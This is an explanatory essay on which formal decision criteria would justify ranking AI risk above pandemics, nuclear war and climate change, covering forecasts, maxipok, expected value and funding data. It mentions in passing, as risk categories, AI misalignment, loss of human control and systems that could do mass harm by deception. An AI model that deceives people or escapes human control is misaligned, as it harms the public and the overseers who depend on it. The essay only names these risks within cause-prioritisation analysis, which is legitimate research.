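# What would make it reasonable to put AI risk ahead of other catastrophic risks? Formal criteria for setting priorities

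## What does it mean to ask for a "reasonable" priority among catastrophic risks?

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would do severe harm across the world, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, extreme climate change or the loss of human control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Money and skilled people are scarce, so those who fund or do work on these risks have to decide which one comes first. Many of them now put AI first, but far fewer state a rule that leads to that choice.

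80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, has documented its ranking of problems unusually well. Its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* places the risks of advanced AI highest, after a search for problems that are big, solvable and neglected by others. These three criteria become a rule only when someone decides how much of one makes up for a lack of another. The organisation once did this with numbers, and in 2016 it scored AI as over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*.

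80,000 Hours has since dropped the numerical estimates. In an online discussion, *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, the staff member who settles the ranking said the estimates had not really driven the staff's views and had given "a misleading sense of precision". Staff and outside advisers now give their opinions, and "there is no formula" for combining them. In *Research process and principles*, 80,000 Hours admits that this is messy but defends it as the better way to decide.

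Judgement without a formula may well be good judgement, but a critic cannot tell whether she disagrees with a probability, the value of future people, or the weight of one against the other. A participant in the same discussion guessed that biological risks would come first if the aim were to reduce global catastrophic risk over the next few decades, and AI would come first if it were to reduce the risk of extinction this century. If he is right, much of the dispute is about which rule to use for ranking the risks.

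### Criteria, programmes and expected value

A decision criterion is a rule that picks out which of the available options are best or permitted, given their possible outcomes and probabilities. "Choose the option with the smallest chance that anyone dies" is a criterion, but "Take AI seriously" is not, because it doesn't pick out any options.

The options are programmes, each a particular way of spending a given sum to reduce a risk, such as three years of research on how to detect deception in AI systems or a network of laboratories that test sewage for new viruses. The baseline probability of a catastrophe is its probability if nobody funds a further programme. The risk reduction is how much the programme lowers that probability, in percentage points (pp). A fall from 5% to 4% is one percentage point, although it removes a fifth of the risk.

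The best-known criterion tells a chooser to maximise expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance that 50 people die is an expected loss of five lives. Expected utility is the same sum taken over utilities, numbers that represent how desirable the decision-maker finds each outcome. In the notation of Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, slightly simplified, an alternative A that leads to outcomes o₁ to oₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ has

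EU(A) = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ).

Utilities need not be proportional to lives. The formula allows someone who finds the death of 100 people more than twice as bad as the death of 50 to assign it more than twice the disutility. Several theorems derive the use of this sum from axioms about rational preference, though philosophers dispute those axioms.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Stefánsson treats a risk as a pair consisting of a probability above zero and an outcome that the decision-maker considers worse than the status quo. His example of a global catastrophe is the Spanish flu, which killed perhaps 50 to 100 million people. It is less clear how bad an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe. The philosopher Martin Peterson has proposed counting any outcome whose utility falls below a certain threshold. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney instead compared risks with the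 same expected number of deaths, and considered the one with more deaths at a lower probability more catastrophic. On this view, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death. Keeney's comparison requires exact probabilities, which, as Stefánsson observes, nobody has for AI, so it cannot be used to determine whether the risk from AI is catastrophic at all.

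To compare programmes, we can define a global catastrophe (G) simply as an event that kills a tenth of the people alive, roughly 800 million today, but leaves humanity able to recover.

An existential catastrophe (X) is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. 80,000 Hours illustrates how this differs from other catastrophes by comparing a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everyone. The second war is about 1% worse if we count only people now alive, but far worse if we also count future generations, because none would exist.

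In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) examines what could replace the vague word "potential". Extinction is the simplest candidate, but it has to be premature, because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only with the heat death of the universe. It also need not be a disaster if equally intelligent and sentient successors take the place of *Homo sapiens*. She therefore revises the definition to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. This still leaves out events that seem about as bad, such as a war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never returns, a totalitarian regime that uses technology to control the world permanently, or a climate that permanently supports far fewer people.

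One could instead define an existential catastrophe as any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Helping a stranger across the road might then qualify, since small acts affect who is later born, and a chain of such effects might end in a permanent tyranny. Greaves finds this implication a little strange, though not fatal to the definition. It leads her towards a definition based on the loss of *expected* value, given the available evidence.

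The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord instead defined the term in terms of the destruction of humanity's potential, and the EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe* follows this usage. If potential means the value of the best future still possible, a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown destroys none of it, because the good future remains possible, though very unlikely. Greaves takes this to show that potential, once made precise in a useful way, is the same as expected value.

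She prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently destroys a large fraction of humanity's expected value. She measures that fraction against what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly, and would accept 90% or 50% as "large". The event must cause the loss rather than reveal it. For example, if a dictatorship secretly makes itself permanent and the public finds out years later, the discovery makes the future look far worse, but the takeover was the catastrophe.

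The choice of definition directly affects the case for prioritizing AI risk. According to 80,000 Hours, one of the gravest AI risks is that dictators and others will use AI to concentrate power, which might end in permanent tyranny without killing everyone. That outcome counts toward the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe only if the definition covers more than extinction. A definition that relies on expected value also risks circularity when the question is whether expected value is the right criterion. Greaves recognizes this and allows users of other decision theories to substitute their own measure. The numerical example below avoids the problem more simply by using X to mean that everyone dies.

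### "Reasonable" and "favour"

"It is reasonable to favour AI risk mitigation" can mean at least nine things, because "reasonable" and "favour" have three senses each.

Calling it "reasonable" to put AI risk first may mean that rationality requires it, so a person would be making a mistake, given her beliefs and aims, if she chose otherwise. It may mean that rationality permits it, so she makes no mistake in putting AI first, and somebody else might make none in putting pandemics first. Or it may mean that the choice is justifiable to others, including those who would bear the risks she does not address.

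Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, formalise the difference between requirement and permission. They call a choice objectively rational if the decision-maker can convince others that she is right to make it, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince her that she is wrong. Convincing someone roughly means having a proof built from accepted facts, logic and axioms about choice. For example, she might have to choose between a bet that pays if some event happens and one that pays the same if it does not, when nobody knows anything about the event's probability. No proof favours either bet, so no one can prove her wrong whichever she picks. Even objective rationality depends on shared premises, since Gilboa and colleagues grant that the axioms people accept may depend on culture or personality.

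A person might follow such a proof and still object that the choice leaves her in danger for other people's benefit. Her objection relies on a different idea of what is reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that the political philosopher John Rawls distinguished the rational, which concerns a person's own good and how she pursues it, from the reasonable, which concerns duties to others and a willingness to cooperate on terms they can accept. In his view, someone who violates the demands of justice may be entirely rational but still unreasonable.

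People who publicly put AI risk first rarely specify which of these they mean. 80,000 Hours' *Our list of the most pressing world problems* describes the list as the staff's best guess and adds that there are "many reasonable ways to disagree". This reads most naturally as a claim of permission, which gives a government or foundation with a different list no reason to think itself mistaken.

Favouring AI may mean funding work on it at all, giving it the largest share of the total, or giving it the next dollar. Funding it at all is a weak commitment, compatible with spending a hundred times as much on pandemics. The largest share and the next dollar should go to different causes more often than people notice. 80,000 Hours estimates that philanthropic spending on climate change was around $6–10 billion a year as of 2024, and that probably around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control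 (keeping AI systems to the aims and limits that people set). Someone can consistently believe that climate change deserves the larger total and AI the next dollar if they think the climate budget already pays for the best opportunities in its field.

80,000 Hours uses "priority" to mean something close to where the next dollar would do the most good. Its list points to where "additional people" can usually make the biggest difference, and Todd, in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, writes about where "an extra person" has the greatest impact. A priority of this kind holds only at a given level of spending. As money and people move into AI, the best opportunities there are taken, and the next dollar may do more good elsewhere.

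### Four tests for a criterion

A criterion that makes AI the reasonable priority, in any of these senses, should pass four tests. The tests concern only the criterion's form, so a bad criterion could pass all four.

1. It names features of risks and not AI itself. Rawls put a similar condition on principles of justice, which, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, may not contain "any proper names or rigged definite descriptions". "The risk from machines that could outthink their makers" is a rigged description: it avoids the word AI and fits nothing else. Probability, number of deaths, irreversibility and neglect are features that any risk might have.

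2. It compares programmes. A ranking of risks depends on how somebody has divided them up. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) folded nuclear weapons into the problem of great power conflict. One entry disappeared and another grew, while the danger from nuclear weapons stayed as it was. Split AI into misuse, loss of control and concentration of power, and each part will look smaller than the whole. A programme with a known cost and known effects is the same programme however the list is drawn up. Besides, a very large risk that nobody knows how to reduce gives a funder nothing to buy.

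3. It states its inputs, so that anyone can see which probabilities, values and weights produce the ranking. This is close to what Rawls called publicity, the condition that people know the principles on which their society runs. False precision was a fair reason for 80,000 Hours to give up its scores, but the test does not demand exact figures. A range is an input too, and so is a bare comparison such as "more likely than a nuclear war", provided that somebody writes it down.

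4. AI could lose under it if the inputs were different. The scoring of 2016 did well here: Effective Altruism Concepts notes that readers could take a quiz and vary the assumptions. A criterion fails if it contains some weight, "transformative importance" perhaps, that its advocate turns up until AI wins whatever the probabilities are. Such a criterion only restates the preference that it should have supported.

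### A numerical example

Suppose a funder must choose between two programmes, each of which would use its entire budget. All the figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and none is an estimate of a real risk.

In this hypothetical example, AI has a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe over some fixed period. Pandemics have a 20% chance of causing a global catastrophe and a 0.5% chance of causing an existential one. We assume that at most one of these events happens, which may not hold in reality but lets us add their probabilities. Programme A cuts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 0.1 percentage points. Programme B cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from pandemics by 1 percentage point and the chance of an existential one by 0.02 percentage points.

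| Outcome | Baseline | With programme A | With programme B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes X (everyone dies) | 5% | 4.9% | 5% |
| A pandemic causes G (a tenth of people die) | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| A pandemic causes X (everyone dies) | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.48% |
| No catastrophe | 74.5% | 74.6% | 75.52% |

Because the funder can pay for only one programme, the choice concerns favour in the sense of the next dollar.

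Several criteria need the severity ratio (x), which is not in the table. It is how many times worse an existential catastrophe is than a global one. If only deaths among people now alive count, x is 10, because G kills a tenth of them and X kills them all. People who also count the lives that later generations would have led will put x far higher. Greaves notes that if the goodness of a world is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives, it follows quite naturally that extinction is enormously bad. The implications of "person-affecting" views, on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, are less clear.

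## Is AI first because it is the most probable catastrophe?

The simplest criterion that could put AI first is to prioritize the most probable catastrophe. A funder using it needs only a probability for each risk, not a severity ratio or a view about future generations. Researchers have collected such probabilities for some years, mostly by asking people to estimate them.

### What forecasters have estimated

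The best-known estimates are in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. AI whose aims conflict with ours was the largest risk, at about 1 in 10, compared with about 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. These are one well-read person's judgements, and Ord warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low.

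The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, asked a larger group in 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. They argued for several months and could earn bonuses for persuading members of the other group. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, which is close to G in the running example. FRI's summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, reports that for all causes combined, the median expert predicted a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster predicted 9% and 1%.

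AI experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about any other topic, according to Big Think's *Will AI kill humanity by 2100?* The experts gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters 0.38%, but both groups considered AI the most likely cause of extinction. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.01% for an engineered pandemic, according to a report on the tournament by the Hungarian news site Index, *A kutatók szerint már 2100-ra kihalhatunk, ez okozhatja a világvégét* (2023). Even the military strategists among the experts gave nuclear war only 0.55%.

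The tournament ended weeks before the release of ChatGPT. FRI has since set up a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and in May and June 2026 asked it about the risk of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts' median forecast was a 2% chance of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2050 and a 5% chance by 2100. For a catastrophe from any cause, their medians were 4.2% and 10%. The panel's superforecasters put the chance of one caused by AI at 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article.

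AI Impacts, a research group, instead surveys people who publish in the field. It collected answers for its fourth survey in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, got replies from about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them. The researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a year earlier the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, from 1,321 answers.

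| Respondents | Event that AI causes | Deadline | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRI tournament, 2022 | At least 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| FRI tournament, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% | Not surveyed |
| FRI's LEAP panel, May–June 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 5% | 2.4% |

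AI experts' estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe was almost six times the superforecasters' in 2022 and about twice theirs in 2026. The 2022 and 2026 panels had different members, so this may not show that anyone changed their mind. AI Impacts' researchers gave extinction or disempowerment a 10% probability, while LEAP's experts gave only 5% to the death of a tenth of humanity, which sounds less severe. The wording may explain part of this, since disempowerment need not kill anyone and AI Impacts' question had no deadline.

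### "Most probable" is ambiguous

You can't apply the rule "work on the most probable catastrophe" until you specify how bad an event must be to count as one. In the running example, pandemics are the most probable cause of a catastrophe of some kind (20.5%, versus 5% for AI), but AI is the most probable cause of an existential catastrophe (5%, versus 0.5% for pandemics).

The same reversal appeared in the 2022 tournament. The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, about twice the chance they gave AI, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

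Lowering the threshold for a catastrophe changes the estimates even more. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. That is about thirty times the same panel's figure for the death of a tenth of humanity. But many other dangers are nearly certain to meet this lower threshold, as Hurricane Katrina did in 2005.

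The probability of an AI catastrophe also depends on which events we attribute to AI. According to Insider.gr, LEAP's forecasters had in mind engineered pathogens and a nuclear exchange that AI escalates, as well as machines that turn on people. A funder could equally classify an AI-designed virus as a pandemic risk. Some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it, while others regarded the non-AI routes as large risks of their own.

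Their answers also varied with the assumed speed of AI progress. FRI described a "slow" world, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a "rapid" one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 2% chance in the slow world and 10% in the rapid one. AI's share of the total risk rose from roughly 30% to about two-thirds. A two-thirds share would make AI the largest single cause, but at 30% it might come second to nuclear war or pandemics, depending on how the rest of the risk is divided.

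### How reliable the estimates are

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction by 2100 in time to learn from it. The economist and columnist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, treats the whole practice as making up a number and giving it a name. (P(doom) is the popular shorthand for a person's probability that AI ends in disaster.)

In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to governments acting on a probability that no one can justify to the public, even if the forecaster arrived at it honestly. People tend to trust a number more than a vague opinion because most published probabilities come from some tested method, but estimates of AI existential risk do not. Narayanan and Kapoor do not oppose forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP.

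The pattern of disagreement supports them. In *The Extinction Tournament*, the writer Scott Alexander points out that experts and superforecasters gave similar estimates in 2022 for risks with clear past data, such as global warming. They disagreed about global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, none of which has a precedent. FRI later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. An estimate that varies by a factor of more than 150 between informed people is hardly enough to justify a ranking by itself, and some theorists would replace it with a range.

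Surveys add problems of their own:

- **Wording matters a great deal.** Portfolio reports that the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2042 (the median date for a 50% chance), but didn't expect every occupation to be automatable until 2098. The two questions sound nearly alike. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* had criticised the framing of the extinction question in the previous survey.

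- **So does who answers.** The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. AI Impacts suspects that its own sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. At the other extreme, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed the audience of a Harvard event on the subject, who gave a mean of 50.5% before it began. The question differed slightly, but people who attend an evening about AI risk are hardly a random sample.

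Superforecasters have the better general record, but they underestimated AI progress even more than the experts did. According to You On AI's *The 9.7 Percent*, a secondary account of FRI's follow-up to the tournament, they had given an average probability of 9.7% to the benchmark results that AI systems went on to achieve, while the experts had given 24.6%. That weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' lower figures on AI risk, but someone who foresees rapid progress may still be wrong about whether it kills people.

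FRI also combines forecasts from four leading AI models. The combined forecast put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 6%, three times the LEAP experts' figure, and the individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. FRI takes these forecasts seriously because a model has matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark, though success on questions that resolve soon may not carry over to 2050. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 241 models' answers to AI Impacts' question and concludes that the answers probably echo training data, including published polls of experts. If so, treating a model's 10% as separate evidence may count the researchers' opinion twice.

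In the tournament, experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about how likely extinction from AI is, but both ranked it above extinction from nuclear war or a pandemic. This ranking depends less on the exact figures and withstands most of the objections above, but it is weak evidence because a shared prejudice could explain it.

### Why a baseline probability cannot rank programmes

Even with perfect estimates, the funder would know how likely each catastrophe is if she does nothing, but not what her money would change.

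In the running example, programme A lowers the chance that AI causes X from 5% to 4.9%. If the programme instead lowered it from 30% to 29.9%, the initial danger would be six times as great, but programme A would still remove the same 0.1 points. The other 29.9 points would remain whichever programme she funded, so they give her no reason to prefer either. The baseline only limits how much a programme can achieve. The chance that a pandemic causes X is 0.5%, so no programme can lower it by more than 0.5 points.

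Someone who ranks risks by baseline probability may be assuming that a given sum removes about the same *fraction* of any risk. If so, the same sum reduces larger risks by more, and the baseline is a fair guide. But programme A removes a fiftieth of the chance that AI causes X, while programme B removes a twentieth of the chance that a pandemic causes G. Baseline probabilities don't show whether real programmes differ this much, and that requires separate evidence.

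It is easy to confuse the total harm a threat could do with the part people might prevent. The Lancet Commission on Global Health Threats in the 21st Century estimated how many years of healthy life the world could lose to various threats by 2100. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* puts the loss from malicious use of AI at about 10.4 billion years, roughly level with natural pandemics and obesity. For climate change, UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity* reports that holding warming to about 1.8°C instead of 4.4°C would save 1.89 billion years. The AI figure is a total loss, while the climate figure is only the part of a loss that people might prevent, so comparing them does not show that AI deserves over five times as much attention as climate change.

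### A study that asked for both

One large study asked experts how much action would lower the probabilities. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study had three rounds and covered 24 risks from AI, and each expert rated only the risks in their own area.

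For each of two scenarios, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to late 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy. In the "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments continue their current practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

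Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. With pragmatic mitigations only five risks stayed above 10%, though none of the 24 fell below 5%. The largest reductions came among risks with high baselines:

| AI risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Fall (pp, rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 |
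| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 7 |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 8 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 10 |

(The baseline for misalignment and the fall for power centralisation come from simple addition and subtraction.)

"Dangerous capabilities" covers systems able to do mass harm, for instance by deception or by designing weapons, whether through misuse or accident. "Competitive dynamics" is the race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. It has the lowest baseline of the five but ties for the largest reduction. Power centralisation has the third-highest baseline and the smallest reduction. A funder would therefore put power centralisation ahead of competitive dynamics when ranking by baseline, but behind it when ranking by reduction.

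I would not put much weight on the exact order, because the study's 95% intervals overlap. The interval is 12.0% to 21.6% for competitive dynamics and 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities.

The two ranges overlap a good deal. Saeri and colleagues also list several possible reasons why high-baseline risks fell furthest. The experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or a larger number may have more room to fall. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. It also didn't estimate the cost of the mitigations or specify exactly what they were, so different experts may have imagined different policies. The reductions therefore reflect what the experts expect from a general effort, and a funder would still need to know what a particular sum would achieve.

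The study can't rank AI against pandemics or nuclear war either, because it covers only AI. Its probabilities look much higher than FRI's mainly because its threshold is lower, at a million deaths rather than roughly 800 million. Adding up the 24 risks would make the comparison less reliable, because they overlap and one disaster could count under several of them. An AI-assisted bioweapon, for example, belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

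### When total probability settles the choice

A better probability rule is to choose the programme that leaves the lowest total probability of catastrophe. This rule is correct under a precise condition that doesn't depend on expected value.

The argument uses stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if, at every level of severity, it is no more likely to lead to an outcome at least that bad, and at some level it is less likely to. A criterion respects stochastic dominance if it always ranks the dominating option higher. This is a modest demand, because the dominating option is safer at some level and more dangerous at none.

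Now suppose that every catastrophe is equally bad. Each option then has only two possible outcomes, catastrophe or no catastrophe, so we can describe it fully by the probability p that at least one catastrophe happens. Take two options with p₁ < p₂.

1. An outcome at least as bad as "no catastrophe" is certain under both options, because every outcome is at least that bad.
2. An outcome at least as bad as "catastrophe" has probability p₁ under the first option and p₂ under the second, so it is less probable under the first.
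3. The first option therefore dominates the second, and any criterion that respects stochastic dominance ranks it higher.

If p₁ = p₂, the options give every level of severity the same probability. A complete criterion, meaning one that compares every pair of options, must then rank them equal if it considers only how bad the outcomes are and how probable. The ranking therefore runs from the lowest total probability of catastrophe to the highest.

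With only two outcomes, a cautious funder and a bold one must agree, as long as both respect dominance. The only controversial part is the assumption that all catastrophes are equally bad. In the running example, the total probability of catastrophe is 25.4% with programme A and 24.48% with programme B, the pandemic programme, so anyone who accepts the assumption must choose B. Few people would accept it, because X kills ten times as many people as G, even without counting future generations.

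Once G and X differ in badness, there are three levels of severity and the proof no longer applies. Programme B leaves a lower probability of an outcome at least as bad as G (24.48% against 25.4%), but Programme A leaves a lower probability of X (5.4% against 5.48%). Neither dominates the other, so probabilities alone don't determine which programme is better.

### Maxipok

Another way to reduce the outcomes to two is to treat everything short of existential catastrophe as acceptable. Nick Bostrom proposed this as the "maxipok" rule, which he set out most fully in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

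Maxipok avoids the faults of a baseline ranking. It compares what actions achieve, adds up existential risk from every source, and makes clear which catastrophes count. In the running example it favours programme A, which leaves a 94.6% chance of an OK outcome against 94.52% with programme B. AI wins because programme A removes more existential risk, and could easily lose. If programme B took 0.12 points off the chance that a pandemic causes X, instead of 0.02, maxipok would favour pandemics, although AI would remain about ten times as likely to cause X. (A funder who could split her budget would also have to work out how the two programmes' effects on survival combine.)

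Maxipok gives no weight to the enormous differences between outcomes on the same side of Bostrom's line. One programme might eliminate a 20% chance that a pandemic kills 800 million people, without changing the risk of extinction. Another might lower the chance of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point. Among people now alive, the first prevents 160 million expected deaths and the second about 80,000, yet under maxipok the second takes priority. Where the line is drawn also matters. On Greaves's definition, a disaster that destroys 70% of humanity's expected value is an OK outcome if the threshold is 90%, but not if it is 50%.

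A more recent criticism concerns differences among the futures that avoid catastrophe. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in his essay series *Better Futures* (2025) that a future in which humanity survives may still fall far short of what it could be. Suppose that humanity has an 80% chance of survival, and that a surviving world would achieve on average 10% of the best possible value. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%. The second gain is 36 times the first, but maxipok gives it no weight. This ratio depends heavily on invented figures, and nobody knows how to make the future perfect. But even a small, lasting improvement could compete with a small reduction in the risk of extinction.

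Bostrom replies that he meant maxipok as a rule of thumb, not an absolute principle, and he accepted that people have moral aims besides preventing existential catastrophe. On this view, a funder who can't work out every consequence of her choice will usually do well to consider existential risk first, because so much more depends on it than on anything else.

This defence is reasonable. It implies that Maxipok works well when the options differ mainly in their effect on existential risk, and when surviving futures are either about equally good or beyond anyone's influence. The rule misleads when one option prevents a huge loss of life short of extinction and the other barely changes the chance of X. To tell which case she is in, the funder has to judge how much worse X is than G, which she can't learn from the probability of an OK outcome.

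## When does expected value favour AI risk mitigation?

To maximise expected value, the funder has to say how much worse X is than G. She can then weigh a small cut in the chance of X against a larger cut in the chance of G. In the running example, expected value favours the AI programme if X is more than 12.5 times as bad as G. People who give much weight to future generations will put the ratio well above 12.5, but people who count only deaths among those now alive will put it below.

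### The break-even ratio

Let G have a badness of 1, so that X has a badness of x. A programme's value is the expected badness it removes.

Programme A lowers the chance of X by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth 0.001x. Programme B lowers the chance of G by 1 point and the chance of X by 0.02 points, which is worth 0.01 + 0.0002x. Programme A is better when

0.001x > 0.01 + 0.0002x,

which simplifies to 0.0008x > 0.01, or x > 12.5. This is the break-even ratio. The baseline probabilities of 5% and 20% play no part in it.

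If only present lives count, x is 10 and programme B has the higher expected value. In a population of 8 billion, programme A prevents 8 million expected deaths. Programme B prevents 9.6 million, 8 million from G and 1.6 million from X.

Now suppose we also count future generations, and that G would leave them as numerous and as well off as they would have been anyway. Let F be the total value of all future generations as a multiple of the value of the present one. The present generation is worth 10 units, so the loss from X is 10(1 + F) units. Expected value favours Programme A when 10(1 + F) > 12.5, which means when all future generations together are worth more than a quarter as much as the present one (F > 0.25).

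Many people would put x far higher. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan, who estimated that 500 trillion people would be born in the future if humanity lasts about 10 million years. If each of them counts as much as a living person, x is about 625,000.

The assumption that G leaves the future intact matters more than it may seem to. The definition of G requires that humanity can recover, which is compatible with some permanent damage, such as worse institutions. If G destroys a fraction d of the future's value on average, then

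x = 10(1 + F) / (1 + 10dF).

As F grows, x approaches 1/d. If G destroys 8% of the future's value or more, x never rises above 12.5, and programme B has the higher expected value however large the future is. Two funders who both care a great deal about future generations can therefore disagree about AI because they disagree about how well civilisation recovers from disasters.

### Why a vast future does not favour AI over other existential risks

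When x is very large, the 0.01 that programme B earns by preventing G hardly matters. Expected value then agrees with maxipok, and programme A wins whenever it cuts the chance of X by more than programme B's 0.02 points. The break-even ratio depends heavily on how much programme A achieves:

| Programme A's cut in the chance of X | Programme A wins if x is above |
|---|---|
| 0.12 pp | 10 |
| 0.1 pp | 12.5 |
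| 0.05 pp | about 33 |
| 0.03 pp | 100 |
| 0.021 pp | 1,000 |
| 0.02 pp or less | never |

The size of the future drops out of comparisons among existential risks, because it multiplies both programmes' effects on X by the same number. An advocate who points to trillions of future people gives the funder a reason to prevent extinction rather than G. To favour AI over engineered pandemics, he also has to show that money spent on AI removes more existential risk. (Stakes without any upper limit raise further problems, which belong with precautionary rules.)

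### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

In real life, nobody hands the funder a table of risk reductions. The three criteria that 80,000 Hours uses can serve as a substitute. Other writers call them importance, tractability and neglectedness, and with the right definitions they multiply to give marginal expected value, the good that the next dollar does:

- Importance is the good done by solving 1% of the problem.
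- Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved by a 1% increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra dollar increases the resources.

The percentages cancel, which leaves good done per dollar. Suppose the AI safety field spends $1 billion and programme A would add $100 million. Solving the whole problem is worth 0.05x, so solving each percent is worth 0.0005x. The programme removes 2% of the risk for a 10% increase in resources, so its tractability is 0.2. The product is 0.0005x × 0.2 × 10 = 0.001x, the same value as before.

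Importance on its own is easy to overrate. 80,000 Hours multiplied a 3% chance of extinction by a population of 10 billion and got 300 million expected deaths, more than it expected from diseases of poverty such as malaria over the next century. That figure, like a baseline probability, covers the whole problem rather than the part a programme would remove.

Neglectedness, too, matters only because a growing field uses up its best opportunities. If doubling any field's budget solved the same share of its problem, the value of the next dollar would be inversely proportional to existing spending. But a very small field may have nobody competent to hire, and a large one may be one step from a useful result. A funder who already knows what a programme would achieve learns nothing more from the three factors.

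### How neglected AI risk is now

AI safety is much less neglected than it was. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that gets most of its money from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gives its recent commitments in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026):

| Year | AI safety | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
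| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | on track for over $1 billion | over $150 million so far |

These figures cover only one funder, but they make some estimates for the whole field look too low. For example, *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026), a scenario model of future donations, starts from total funding of $220 million in 2025. It uses a strict definition of AI safety, which may explain part of the gap.

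The number of full-time staff at AI safety organisations has also grown, from about 400 in 2022 to roughly 1,100 in 2025, about 600 of whom worked in technical research. These figures leave out people who do relevant work at universities and companies that don't describe themselves as AI safety organisations.

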